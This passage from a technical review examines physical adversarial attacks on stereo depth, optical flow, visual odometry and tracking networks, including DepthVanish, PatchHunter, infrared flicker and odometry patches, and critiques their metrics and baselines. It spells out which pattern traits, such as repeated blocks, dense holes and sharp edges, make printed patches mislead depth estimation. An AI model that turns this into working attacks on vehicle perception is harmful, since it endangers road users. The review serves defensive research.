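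At 5 metres the true disparity is about 78 pixels. If RAFT-Stereo's average end-point error of 66 pixels consistently lowers the disparity, 12 pixels remain, which would put the poster at a depth of about 33 metres, distant but not infinitely far. Xing and colleagues regard an object as having disappeared when D1 exceeds 80%, which DepthVanish achieved on three of the five networks. PSMNet was the most resistant, although they describe it as outdated and easy to disturb. Its averaging step might be the reason, because the output can only approach zero if almost all of the probability moves to disparities near zero.

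The patch made from Berger and colleagues' perturbation had little effect, but this is a weak comparison because, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, the perturbation was designed to cover the whole image. The fixed grid is a better baseline. Results were similar on a second driving dataset, DrivingStereo, in sunny, cloudy, foggy and rainy scenes.

### Attacking nine networks at four stages

Liu and colleagues asked whether ordinary pixel-by-pixel optimisation can produce a patch that obeys stereo consistency, works in many scenes and transfers to other networks. They attacked nine networks, including PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and the newer Monster and Mocha. For each network they made four patches, each aimed at a different stage of matching.

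The first patch is designed to make the features of its two copies dissimilar. The second is designed to give the scores in the matching volume several peaks, so that no disparity stands out, and the third does the same to the volume after the network has smoothed it. The fourth maximises the squared error of the final disparity. Each patch measured 150 by 300 pixels and covered 9.4% of the image, as much as an object two metres high and four metres wide would cover at a distance of 10 metres. The researchers optimised the patches on KITTI's 200 training pairs and tested them on the 200 test pairs. The true disparities of the test pairs aren't public, so the reference values were presumably estimates or values assigned to the patch.

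Nine networks form 72 pairs, each with a source network, for which the attacker makes the patch, and a different target network. Liu and colleagues count a transfer as poor if the target gets less than a tenth of the patch's pixels wrong by the usual D1 criterion. An earlier version of the same study, *Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), gives the score for every pair, and the averages in the second column come from those scores.

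| Stage attacked | Average D1 on the source network | Poor transfers | Poor transfers with a repeated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | 0.36 | 85% | 19% |
| Matching volume | 0.41 | 92% | 22% |
| Smoothed volume | 0.49 | 100% | 28% |
| Final disparity | 0.81 | 100% | 29% |

At later stages, the patch works better on the network it was optimised on but transfers worse to others. One would expect this if the optimiser exploits details of that network rather than a weakness they all share.

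The first attack made less than 1% of the patch's pixels wrong on FastACVNet, StereoBase and Mocha, although Liu and colleagues describe all four attacks as effective when the attacker has the network's weights. It may have failed because it tries to make the encoder respond differently to two inputs that stereo consistency keeps nearly identical. Patch size also matters a lot. Shrinking the PSMNet patch to 100 by 200 pixels cut the share of wrong pixels on PSMNet itself from 70% to 21%.

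They also tried three standard techniques for improving transfer, with little success. One was to optimise a patch on three networks at once. These patches scored 0.014 at most, but they failed even on the three networks they were optimised on. The optimisation had evidently gone wrong, so the result doesn't show whether a working patch of this kind would transfer.

The 11 feature-stage transfers that reached a tenth all came from two patches, those for PSMNet and WStereo, and both had developed repetitive textures. Liu and colleagues then forced the repetition by optimising a small tile and copying it across the patch. The last column of the table shows how much this helped. But some targets remained difficult. Over all four stages, no tiled patch made for another network caused errors in more than 22% of its pixels on RAFT-Stereo, and most stayed below 5%. The researchers suggest that RAFT-Stereo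 uses enough context from the wider image to depend less on local matches. Monster adds depth cues from a single image, and Mocha has a component that reduces confusion from repeated structures.

### PatchHunter: a search through designed patterns

If repetition transfers better than optimised detail, an attacker may not need to optimise pixels. Liu and colleagues built their attack, PatchHunter, on this idea. It searches through patterns that a person could describe in words. Each pattern combines one option from each of nine lists: shape, holes, repetition, brightness, colour, texture type, texture fineness, texture orientation and blur. Removing duplicates left about 44,000 combinations.

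A small policy network proposes a combination. A program draws the patch, pastes it into random KITTI pairs, runs the target and returns the share of wrong pixels as a reward. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to propose combinations that scored well. The search is a query-based black-box attack because it uses only the target's outputs, and it stops after at most 800 proposals. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good patterns, did slightly better on PSMNet (0.863 versus 0.842) and worse on LightStereo (0.667 versus 0.796). Strong patterns are probably common in this collection, since two different methods can find them in so few tries.

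On KITTI, the networks got between 62% and 90% of the pixels wrong in the patterns that the search had selected for them. Liu and colleagues write that this equals or exceeds the best results of attacks that use the networks' weights, but their scores support that only for WStereo and StereoBase. The other seven networks made more errors on the best pixel-optimised patch. Unimatch, for example, got 97% of that patch's pixels wrong, compared with 62% for PatchHunter.

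PatchHunter's advantage is that its patterns transfer well between networks. None of the 72 transfers was poor, and in 60% of them the target network got more than half of the patch wrong. The weakest transfer scored 0.18 and the strongest 0.87. RAFT-Stereo was again among the harder targets, but it still got 19% to 46% of the patch's pixels wrong for every pattern found on another network. Searching on several networks at once often improved transfer. A pattern found on PSMNet alone scored 0.33 on Mocha, while one found on PSMNet, WStereo and RAFT-Stereo together scored 0.70.

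The researchers also placed the patterns in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a virtual car approached them from 10 metres to 2 metres in four street scenes. Scores on the source networks ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. Most transfers to other networks remained strong, but some were weak, such as the StereoBase pattern's 0.12 on RAFT-Stereo. In a separate test in one suburban scene, the patterns still scored above 0.2 in heavy rain and fog, at a rotation of 45 degrees, at distances of 8 to 10 metres, and with stereo baselines from 0.2 to 0.54 metres. CARLA only rendered the images, and the car didn't act on the depth estimates.

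A score above 0.2 can still mean a small depth error. At 7 metres, a pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by just over 3 pixels, which can move the estimated depth by as little as 40 centimetres. Liu and colleagues therefore also report end-point error, which was above 3 pixels in every KITTI transfer. Errors of that size rule out a negligible effect, but they don't show that the patch looked far away, or even further away than it was.

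### What the effective patterns have in common

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the patterns share three traits: closely spaced holes, repeated blocks and no blur. They argue that repetition creates false matches, that sharp edges keep those matches strong, and that holes disrupt the later smoothing, which assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar depths. Removing any one trait from the patterns for PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and LightStereo reduced the damage.

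Only five of the nine listed patterns have all three traits. The patterns for StereoBase and Mocha have no holes, although Mocha's has the highest score of all on its own network. The WStereo pattern is slightly blurred. The Unimatch pattern counts as having no repeated blocks, but this exception means little because the pattern is a single solid colour, which looks the same with or without repetition, and its regular holes repeat anyway.

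The three traits aren't sufficient either. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept all three and filled each block with a black-to-white gradient. Changing only the gradient's direction moved the score from 0.01 to 0.49 on Unimatch, from 0.03 to 0.72 on StereoBase and from 0.19 to 0.79 on Mocha. The best direction also differed between networks. The traits seem to make a strong pattern more likely, but an attacker without access to the target network could still choose a weak one.

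Some of the effect may not be specific to attacks. The patterns for FastACVNet and Monster are plain white with regular holes, like a garden trellis. Stereo networks are often inaccurate on fine structures and on surfaces without texture, as Liu and colleagues note. Testing ordinary fences and railings of the same size would show how much PatchHunter adds to this weakness.

In CARLA, the Mocha pattern also badly distorted the disparities from three classical stereo methods, which use no neural network. In optical flow, by contrast, the patch of Ranjan and colleagues hardly affected classical methods. The stereo evidence is example images rather than scores, but it supports the view that these patterns exploit matching itself rather than a weakness specific to neural networks.

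### Do stereo patches transfer?

The two studies' results conflict less than their summaries suggest. The transfer failures of 85% to 100% apply to patches whose pixels the optimiser could set freely. DepthVanish restricts the patch to a repeating pattern of large black or white areas. It is more like the tiled patches and PatchHunter, which also transfer much better.

The two groups also agree about RAFT-Stereo. Xing and colleagues found that repetition without gaps barely changed its estimate, and Liu and colleagues found that tiled patches rarely transferred to it. Both groups got better results by interrupting the pattern at regular intervals, Xing and colleagues with printed gaps and Liu and colleagues with holes. Because they used different methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. However, a hole differs from a printed gap because it shows a background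 at a different true depth.

It is still uncertain how well DepthVanish transfers. In one KITTI scene, a patch made for PSMNet strongly affected the other four networks, and Xing and colleagues write that, in their experience, all patches with clear gaps transfer. But they support this with images rather than scores for each pair of networks, and they acknowledge in the appendix that some KITTI results were unsatisfying. PatchHunter's evidence is more complete, with 72 scored pairs, but its looser definition of an error makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. Neither study tested the other's patches. Their scores on RAFT-Stereo, 89% for DepthVanish and 86% for PatchHunter, aren't directly comparable because the first counts pixels that seem to be far away and the second counts pixels with any error above the usual threshold.

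### Which attack came first

At least two patch attacks on stereo networks preceded DepthVanish, although Xing and colleagues cite a lack of such attacks to explain their choice of baselines. They present DepthVanish as the first patch attack that works both digitally and physically against leading stereo networks. By 2022, Cheng, Healey and Wu had confined an attack to a patch and kept the two views consistent wherever both cameras could see the surface. In their KITTI example, the attack severely damaged GANet-Deep's output, while a network of their own design resisted it much better.

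The second is *Physical Attack for Stereo Matching* by Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2024), a five-page conference paper from a different group than PatchHunter's. According to the PatchHunter study, they enforced consistency between the views and tested the patch in the real world, but only on static images. PatchHunter's fourth objective, maximising the squared disparity error, follows this paper. Of these works, Liu, Zhai and colleagues have the best claim to having made the first physical patch against stereo, though DepthVanish may still have been the first to succeed physically against RAFT-Stereo and STTR specifically.

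PatchHunter's claim to be the first stereo attack without pixel optimisation is compatible with both. Schrodi and colleagues had already done without pixel optimisation in optical flow, where they drew an effective striped patch by hand. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, by Zhao, Huai and colleagues, claims another first, for replacing the flat patch with a texture that covers a three-dimensional object.

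## Physical tests: printed patterns and lights in front of real cameras

Printing a patch and filming it takes away the attacker's exact control over every pixel, which is their main advantage in digital tests. Results are also harder to score, because an ordinary street or room lacks KITTI's measurements of true motion and depth. Physical tests on flow and stereo are fewer and smaller than the digital ones, and several produced pictures but no error figures.

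### A printed patch in front of two flow networks

Ranjan and colleagues printed the "universal" patch they had optimised on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, put it in a fixed position in a real scene, and ran FlowNetC and FlowNet2 on video of the scene. The camera moved in some recordings and stood still in others. FlowNetC failed equally badly in both cases, and FlowNet2 failed more when the camera moved. When a person in the scene covered the patch, its effect on FlowNetC disappeared.

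Covering the patch rules out the room, the lighting and the camera as causes of the failure, but it doesn't show that the pattern had to be optimised. In edited frames, the striped disc that Schrodi and colleagues drew by hand degraded FlowNetC nearly as much as an optimised patch, so a printed poster with plain stripes might have worked too.

Ranjan and colleagues published a video and still images of this test but no error figures. They would have needed to measure the true motion if the camera was moving. With a stationary camera, the true flow is zero except on moving objects, so they could have used the average length of the predicted vectors on the background as a fair measure of the error.

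The test also left out PWC-Net and SpyNet, which had resisted the patch in edited frames. If Ranjan and colleagues prepared the video as they had prepared the KITTI frames, they again gave FlowNetC and FlowNet2 inputs on the wrong scale. Correcting the scale in the digital tests removed most of FlowNet2's apparent weakness, so the physical result for FlowNet2 is less certain than the one for FlowNetC.

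Schrodi and colleagues concluded that minor changes to a network's architecture are enough to avoid physical patch attacks on flow. Their results for Robust FlowNetC come from edited frames. The results probably hold for printed patches too, but a printed test would have been a more direct check.

For several years, surveys found only one physical attack on optical flow, the one by Ranjan and colleagues. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 150 papers and listed 46 physical attacks, one of them on flow. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) covered 94 attacks and again described only one on flow. Most of the work in both surveys concerns classifiers, object detectors and face recognition. The low count shows how rarely researchers had tried to attack flow physically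 and isn't evidence that flow networks resist printed patterns.

### DepthVanish on a phone and a depth camera

For stereo, Xing and colleagues printed their DepthVanish patches, which repeat a tile with gaps between the copies, and mounted them on a white board. They had no stereo camera that recorded colour images, so they photographed each scene twice with a phone, moving it 30 centimetres sideways between shots, and ran the stereo networks on these pairs. The area under the patch generally appeared further away than it was, but the effect was weaker than in edited images. Xing and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting and the imprecise way they took the photographs.

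Taking the two pictures separately can cause depth errors even without a patch. If the phone had KITTI's focal length of 721 pixels and the shots were taken 30 centimetres apart, an object 5 metres away would have a disparity of 43 pixels. Turning the phone sideways by one degree between shots would shift the second image by about 13 pixels. If that shift lowered the disparity to 31 pixels, the object would appear to be 7 metres away. If the phone instead tilted up or down by one degree, the correct match would lie about 13 pixels above or below the row that the network searches. Software can correct some of these errors. They also affect the board around the patch, so comparing the patch's depth with the board's is safer than relying on the patch's absolute depth.

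Xing and colleagues therefore also tested the Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera with two built-in image sensors. They showed it patches optimised on KITTI for each of the five networks, without adapting them to the camera, and varied the angle and distance. They report that the patches disturbed the depth map in every case. A print made from Berger and colleagues' full-image perturbation had little effect on either the camera or RAFT-Stereo. That perturbation also repeats a tile, so repetition alone doesn't explain the patches' effect.

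The results from the camera are depth maps, with no figures for the percentage of wrong pixels or the error in metres. They show that the attack can work on a commercial product, but not how often it works or how large the error usually is.

### What the camera's failure says about non-neural matching

The D435i is a D435 with a motion sensor added. According to *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025), the D435 computes depth on board and projects infrared points onto the scene to make matches easier to find. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) describes the matching hardware in the D400 family, which includes both cameras. The hardware compares small neighbourhoods using the census transform and other similarity measures, then combines the estimates of neighbouring pixels. The paper names semi-global matching as a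 published example of such a method.

*Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation* (2022) simulates this kind of camera with a specific version of these steps. Its census transform describes each pixel p by a string of bits, each of which compares two pixels on opposite sides of p:

bₖ(p) = 1 if I(p + oₖ) > I(p − oₖ), otherwise 0

where oₖ is a small offset. The matching cost C(p, d) is the number of bits that differ between pixel p in one image and its candidate match at disparity d in the other. Semi-global matching then looks for a disparity map D with a low total cost:

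E(D) = Σ C(p, D(p)) + P₁·n₁ + P₂·n₂

Here n₁ is the number of neighbouring pixel pairs whose disparities differ by 1, and n₂ is the number whose disparities differ by more. P₁ and P₂ are fixed penalties that favour smooth surfaces. The simulation approximates the minimum by adding up costs along four directions through the image. Designers wrote these rules by hand, so there are no trained weights to attack.

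The method still has trouble with repetition, because a repeating texture produces repeating bit strings, which give several disparities the same matching cost. Inside the patch, a surface at a constant wrong disparity is as smooth as one at the correct disparity, so the smoothness penalties don't favor either, and only the patch's edges can help identify the correct one.

The census transform also ignores how much brighter one pixel is than another. Faded ink or a shadow over the whole patch leaves the bits unchanged as long as the brighter pixel of each pair stays brighter. This helps the camera in poor light, but a repetitive patch can also still work when it is printed inaccurately.

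The RealSense result therefore suggests that DepthVanish exploits an ambiguity in matching rather than a quirk of trained networks. This agrees with example images from Liu and colleagues, in which a PatchHunter pattern distorted the output of three classical stereo methods. The camera's failure is also not evidence about commercial products that run neural networks.

The failure is more serious if the patch looked far away than if it left a hole in the depth map. A robot can treat a hole as an unknown area and stop, whereas a false distance could make it drive on. A repetitive patch should often leave a hole, because the simulated camera includes a uniqueness test, which normally discards a match if another is nearly as good, and Intel's design emphasises avoiding false depth values. Xing and colleagues don't report how much of the patch had a false distance and how much had no depth, or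 whether the infrared projector was on. The projector's dots don't repeat with the printed pattern, so they should help the camera find the right match, at least at short range and out of bright sunlight.

### PatchHunter on a ground vehicle

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed physical test of a stereo patch, targeting the networks Mocha and Monster. They drove an unmanned ground vehicle with two industrial cameras, 30 centimetres apart, towards a pair of patches. Each approach went from 10 metres to 2 metres and produced about 144 stereo image pairs. They then swapped the patches and repeated the test, in case one position was easier than the other.

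One patch was a tile that they had optimised pixel by pixel on another network, WStereo, and then repeated. The other combined the three traits that they consider most important in PatchHunter's patterns: closely spaced holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges. The patches were about a metre across and had roughly the same total area. These are the D1 scores, meaning the share of each patch's pixels with a wrong disparity:

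| Condition | Pixel-optimised patch | PatchHunter-style patch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 2–4 m | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| Distance 4–6 m | 0.072 | 0.672 |
| Distance 6–8 m | 0.039 | 0.373 |
| Distance 8–10 m | 0.082 | 0.223 |
| Low light | 0.046 | 0.428 |
| Normal light | 0.208 | 0.702 |
| Direct noon sun | 0.030 | 0.407 |
| First road | 0.205 | 0.719 |
| Second road | 0.133 | 0.770 |
| Car park | 0.186 | 0.639 |
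| Turned 45° left | 0.038 | 0.547 |
| Turned 30° left | 0.192 | 0.606 |
| Turned 30° right | 0.121 | 0.643 |
| Turned 45° right | 0.022 | 0.570 |

(Liu and colleagues write that the car park score exceeded 0.67, but their table gives 0.639.)

The PatchHunter-style patch scored higher than the pixel-optimised patch in every condition. Liu and colleagues emphasise low light, where it scored above 0.4 and the pixel-optimised patch stayed near zero, but direct sun weakened both patches as much as low light did. The pixel-optimised patch did poorly even though the researchers had used expectation over transformation to prepare it, but not the other patch, for changes in viewing conditions.

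However, the comparison favoured the designed pattern. Liu and colleagues had identified its three traits by searching on nine networks, including both targets, Mocha and Monster, while the pixel-optimised patch came from WStereo and had to transfer to both. The test shows that the designed pattern transfers better than this patch, but not that it would beat a patch optimised directly on Mocha or Monster.

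Distance had the largest effect. Between 8 and 10 metres, the PatchHunter-style patch made only 22% of its pixels wrong. A car at 50 km/h would cover the entire test distance in under 0.6 seconds, so these results are more relevant to slow robots and parking than to ordinary driving. The vehicle recorded images but did not steer or brake based on the estimated depth.

As in the digital tests, a high D1 score can come from small depth errors, especially at close range. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and KITTI's focal length, a pixel 3 metres away counts as wrong once its depth is off by about 15 centimetres. At 9 metres, the depth has to be off by at least a metre. The score of 0.907 between 2 and 4 metres therefore doesn't mean the patch vanished. Liu and colleagues don't report errors in metres for this test.

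The reference values are another weakness. The vehicle had no laser scanner, so the researchers painted over the patches in the recorded images with unusual solid colours, ran the target network on the result, and used its estimate as the true disparity. The score therefore measures the difference between two outputs of the same network. The researchers judged the reference estimates accurate, but stereo networks often struggle with surfaces that have no texture. A laser scanner or measured distances would have provided an independent reference.

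Liu and colleagues also varied the patch itself. Four textures scored between 0.602 and 0.739, so texture mattered less than distance or lighting. Dense holes scored 0.628 and sparse holes 0.585, a small difference for a trait that they consider essential. Oddly, the smallest patch, about a third of full size, scored highest at 0.709, while the full patch scored 0.602 and a version about two-thirds as large scored 0.523. The researchers suggest that a small patch blends into the background more easily, and that a few wrong pixels make up a larger share of it. Either way, D1 scores for patches of different sizes are hard to compare.

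Like the digital tests, this one had no ordinary fence or trellis as a control, so it doesn't show how much of the error is specific to the attack.

### Passive patches and active emitters

All the attacks above use a passive patch, whose pattern stays the same from frame to frame. If the lighting also stays the same, each point on the patch keeps its brightness, so the correct flow satisfies the brightness constancy equation. The attacker has to make the network output the wrong flow even though the correct flow still fits the images.

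An active emitter is a light source that changes what the camera sees between frames. For a point on the lit surface, the equation becomes

I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t) + Δ

where Δ is the change in brightness caused by the emitter. The correct flow no longer satisfies brightness constancy, so the attacker doesn't need a repeating texture or any other source of false matches.

Horn and Schunck's linear equation shows how a change in lighting can create false motion. For motion along a row, it gives u = −(∂E/∂t)/(∂E/∂x). If a stationary surface's brightness rises by 5 levels per pixel from left to right and a lamp adds 20 levels between two frames, the equation gives u = −4, a motion of 4 pixels to the left. On an evenly coloured surface, the brightness has no slope, so the equation has no solution. Flow networks don't solve this equation and can learn to tolerate some changes in brightness,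 so the example doesn't predict the size of a network's error.

Flicker doesn't affect stereo in the same way, because a stereo camera normally takes both pictures at the same moment. The light changes in both views together, so the correct match remains. A light can fool a stereo system only if it looks different to the two cameras. The 2022 attack *DoubleStar* creates this difference by aiming two strong light sources at them. Liu and colleagues call it the only known active attack on stereo depth and write that it works reliably only in low light.

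Other papers define active and passive attacks differently. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call an attack passive if it needs no action from the attacker after deployment. By their definition, a scratch on a camera lens is passive even though the streaks it causes appear only when a bright light shines on it. They tested depth estimation and object detection from a single image, so their results don't show whether a scratch would mislead flow or stereo networks.

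He and colleagues' definition helps in judging risk, because a poster can affect every passing vehicle without further effort from the attacker. A projector or a set of controlled lights needs power and often a nearby operator, but it lets the attacker adjust the light as the scene changes.

### Infrared lights against RAFT and PWC-Net

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used infrared lights mounted on an object to hide its motion. The lights changed in brightness from frame to frame. People can't see them, but a camera without an infrared-blocking filter records them. The lights are meant to make the network output a blank flow field, so that software looking for moving objects would find none.

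The target was a plastic plate on a track inside a closed box, filmed from 30 to 120 centimetres away. You and colleagues tested RAFT and PWC-Net and reported two scores of their own, "invisibility" and "imperceptibility", both of which should rise when the attack succeeds. They published scores with and without the attack for different numbers of RAFT's repeated updates, including these:

| Updates in RAFT | Invisibility, no attack | Invisibility, attack | Imperceptibility, no attack | Imperceptibility, attack |
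|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| 9 | 0.813 | 0.935 | 0.919 | 0.988 |
| 12 | 0.820 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.982 |
| 15 | 0.814 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.989 |

The attack raised both scores in every row, but the formulas don't match what You and colleagues write about them. They define invisibility as

|O| / (H × W × C)

where O is the flow, H and W are the height and width of the image, and C is the number of channels. They write that the score approaches 1 when the flow is blank. But a blank flow field contains only zeros, which gives a score of 0.

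The formula makes sense if O is a colour picture of the flow, with values between 0 and 1. Such pictures usually show stillness as white, so a blank one would score 1. But the score would then depend on the direction of motion as well as its speed, because these pictures use a different colour for each direction. A pure yellow pixel has an average value of 0.67 and a pure red one 0.33, although both can represent equally fast motion.

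The imperceptibility score is 1 minus the average variance within small windows of the output. You et al. write that a high score means the flow is chaotic, but a high score comes from low variance, which means the output is uniform. If the values lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the score can't fall below 0.75. This explains why even RAFT's output without an attack scores above 0.9. A blank output raises both scores, and neither score compares the estimated motion with the true motion.

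If invisibility refers to a colour picture, the result is a partial success. With 12 updates, the lights reduced the output's distance from a blank picture from 0.180 to 0.081, removing a little over half of the visible motion signal. With 5 updates, they removed about a third.

Some of the other tests are hard to interpret because they lack scores without the attack. In one, RAFT's invisibility fell from 0.929 to 0.838 as the plate's speed rose from 6 to 33 centimetres per second (only 1.2 km/h). RAFT had scored about 0.82 without the lights in the test above, so the attack may have had little effect at the highest speed.

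The scores changed little with the camera's distance, which You and colleagues take as a sign that the attack works in a wide range of settings. But the attack could be weakening with distance even if the score stays steady. An object four times as far away covers only a sixteenth of the area in the image, so if the background is blank, the invisibility score should rise with distance even without an attack.

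The attack also weakened in the brightest ambient light, where the infrared lights contributed less to the plate's brightness. The box used LED lamps, which typically emit much less infrared than the sun, so daylight could be a harder test than the brightest setting in the box.

You et al. developed the light patterns in the same kind of set-up they used for testing, and didn't compare the attack with any other method. Removing parts of the objective used to choose the patterns lowered invisibility by only 0.01 to 0.03, about as much as some of the scores varied between measurements. Random flicker might therefore work nearly as well, but they didn't test it. The study makes it plausible that changing patterns of infrared light can disrupt RAFT and PWC-Net at close range, but it doesn't reliably estimate the effect on a car or a person outdoors.

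### Recurring gaps between digital and physical results

Attacks on other vision tasks also tend to weaken in the real world. Wei and colleagues describe posters designed to fool semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image. The posters lost much of their effect in the real world. They also report on a stop-sign attack whose success rate was 85.6% indoors and 72.5% outdoors.

In stereo, the weakening seems to depend on the kind of pattern. Repeated blocks and holes are large features that a camera can still record in poor light or at an angle, while finely optimised colours are easier to lose. The vehicle test fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the pixel-optimised patch was both printed and transferred to another network, and either step could have weakened it. Researchers could separate the two effects by pasting the same patch digitally into recordings of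 the same scene, running the same network and comparing the scores. None of the physical tests above includes this comparison.

A more basic problem is that the physical tests lack independent measurements. In digital flow and stereo tests, KITTI's laser scanner provides true values for much of each scene. Ranjan and colleagues and Xing and colleagues published no error figures for their physical tests, Liu and colleagues took their reference from the target network, and You and colleagues used scores that don't require true flow. A weaker effect in a physical test may therefore come from the attack, the camera or the measurement method.

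Physical results are also hard to repeat. Guesmi and colleagues point to differences in materials, lighting, camera settings and placement, and to the cost of making the objects. They found no standard benchmark for physical attacks. Researchers could test new networks without printing everything again if they had a shared set of recordings, with measured depth and motion, that showed both adversarial patches and ordinary objects such as fences and striped posters.

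## Experiments on systems that use many frames: odometry, tracking and action recognition

A flow or stereo network processes each pair of images separately. Many camera systems instead keep information from earlier frames, such as an estimate of where the camera is or where a pedestrian last appeared. This can protect them from a patch, since they can ignore an error that lasts only a frame or two. But once an error gets into the stored estimate, it can affect later frames even after the patch has stopped working.

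### Visual odometry and accumulated drift

Visual odometry works out a camera's path from its video by estimating how the camera moved between each frame and the next. The 4 × 4 matrix δₜ holds the rotation and translation of step t, and the product of all the matrices up to a given frame gives the camera's position and orientation at that frame. An error in one step therefore shifts the rest of the path.

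Take a drone that flies at 5 metres per second and records 30 frames per second, so that it covers about 17 centimetres per frame. Suppose the odometry makes a small error in every frame. The table shows how far to one side of the true position the estimate ends up:

| Error in every frame | After 60 frames (10 m) | After 240 frames (40 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm sideways, always the same way | 0.60 m | 2.4 m |
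| 1 cm sideways, left or right at random | 0.08 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.1° turn, always the same way | 0.52 m | 8.3 m |
| 0.1° turn, left or right at random | 0.08 m | 0.62 m |

If the sideways error is the same in every frame, the total drift grows in proportion to the number of frames n. Random sideways errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the drift grows only with √n. Turning errors build up faster because each one changes the direction of all later steps. The drift they cause grows roughly with n² if they are constant, and its standard deviation grows roughly with n√n if they are random. A printed patch could plausibly cause constant errors, because it looks almost the same from one frame to the next.

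Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, optimised patches for this accumulated error. Their objective was to maximise

‖q(δ̂₀·δ̂₁·…) − q(δ₀·δ₁·…)‖

where δ̂ₜ is the estimated step with the patch in view, δₜ is the true step, and q extracts the position from the product. During optimisation they added up this error over shorter stretches of the path as well. Counting only stretches that began at the start of the flight worked best on flights the optimiser had seen, and counting stretches from anywhere in the flight worked best on new ones.

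Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, which estimates optical flow with a version of PWC-Net and infers the camera's motion from the flow. In the two-frame tests, patches had barely changed PWC-Net's average error. The researchers gave TartanVO the true length of every step, since a vehicle can usually estimate its own speed. The patch could therefore change the direction of the estimated steps but not their length.

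The simulated data consisted of 100 flights of about 10 metres each in a rendered city. The patch was a 30-metre square on the side of a building and covered 22% of the image on average. For the real data, a small drone made 48 flights of about 1.6 metres in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system recorded its true path. Here the patch covered about 9% of the image. The results are the final position error as a share of the distance flown:

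| Test | No adversarial patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, separate patch for each flight | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one patch for all flights | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, one patch, new flights | 26% | 61% |
| Real video, separate patch for each flight | 15% | 34% |
| Real video, one patch for all flights | 15% | 22% |
| Real video, one patch, new flights | 15% | 19% |
| Simulated, odometry steering the drone | 63% | 71% |

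(The values without a patch are calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.) Because the step lengths were correct, these shares can be read as errors in direction. If the true and estimated paths were both straight, an error of 26% would mean the heading was about 15 degrees off, 61% about 36 degrees, and 103% about 62 degrees.

Random patterns, and the adversarial pattern with its pixels shuffled, gave slightly smaller errors than no pattern, so the damage came from the adversarial pattern's structure and not from having a colourful object in view. The error also depended heavily on the patch's size. On new simulated flights, it was 26% without a patch, 31% with a patch covering 7.5% of the image, and 48% with one covering 10%. Even the smaller patch was a square almost 19 metres wide.

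The real-video result for new flights is small in absolute terms, since 4% of 1.6 metres is 6 or 7 centimetres. Although the paper's title calls the attack physical, software inserted the patch into the recorded frames, using the position and brightness of a real surface in the arena. The test therefore includes real camera motion but not the losses from printing and filming the patch.

In the last row of the table, a simple navigation program used the estimates to steer the simulated drone towards a target 45 metres away. The patch raised the error by only about an eighth, and Nemcovsky and colleagues point out that the error was already large without it. They conclude that a patch could push a vehicle onto a collision course, but ten flights with such a large baseline error are weak evidence for that. Testing the patch on a more accurate odometry system would give a clearer answer.

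Many robots use visual SLAM, which builds a map while it tracks the camera. When such a system recognises a place it has visited before, it can correct the drift since the last visit. This should limit the damage from a patch that causes a slow bias, but it also gives the attacker another target. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite work by Ikram and colleagues (2022), in which simple, highly textured patches made SLAM systems misidentify places. One such false match can distort a long stretch of the estimated path at once. Chen, Wang and colleagues also report, in *Adversary is on the Road*, that an inconspicuous patch on the road altered a SLAM system's estimated position.

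In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used an active attack, a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction. In simulation, it caused serious errors in odometry that tracks distinctive points from frame to frame. Such odometry assumes that the scene is static, so it can go wrong even when it correctly matches the moving points on the display.

### Action recognition

A two-stream classifier recognises actions with one network for ordinary frames and another for optical flow, and combines their outputs. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) attacked such a classifier on UCF-101, a dataset of short clips showing 101 kinds of action. The attack made the classifier much less accurate and also transferred to networks whose weights they had not used. However, they made sparse, imperceptible changes to the video instead of adding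 a patch, so their results don't show whether a poster in the background could change the label.

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) used flickering light to carry out the attack physically instead of in the image file. The light source counts as an active emitter under the definitions used for flow and stereo.

Using more frames wouldn't necessarily protect a classifier from a printed patch. If a network averages its evidence over 16 frames, an error in one frame has a sixteenth of its original effect, and random errors in all 16 shrink to a quarter of their size, but an error that is the same in every frame doesn't shrink. For the flow half of a two-stream classifier, the choice of flow network would probably matter more than the length of the clip. FlowNetC would feed it false motion from across the scene, while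 RAFT's flow around a patch would be nearly correct.

### Multi-object tracking: ignoring short errors and prolonging others

A self-driving car needs to know where nearby objects are and how they are moving. The usual method is to run an object detector on every frame and link the detections into tracks. A Kalman filter stores each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and corrects the prediction using the new detection. The system matches detections to tracks by how much their boxes overlap.

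Trackers tolerate brief detection errors by design. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied how this affects attacks on the detector in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. With settings that the paper cites as recommended for 30 frames per second, a new object gets a track only after the detector has found it in 6 frames, and an existing track survives until the detector has missed its object for 60 frames. A patch that hides a car from the detector therefore has to work for two seconds before the car's track disappears.

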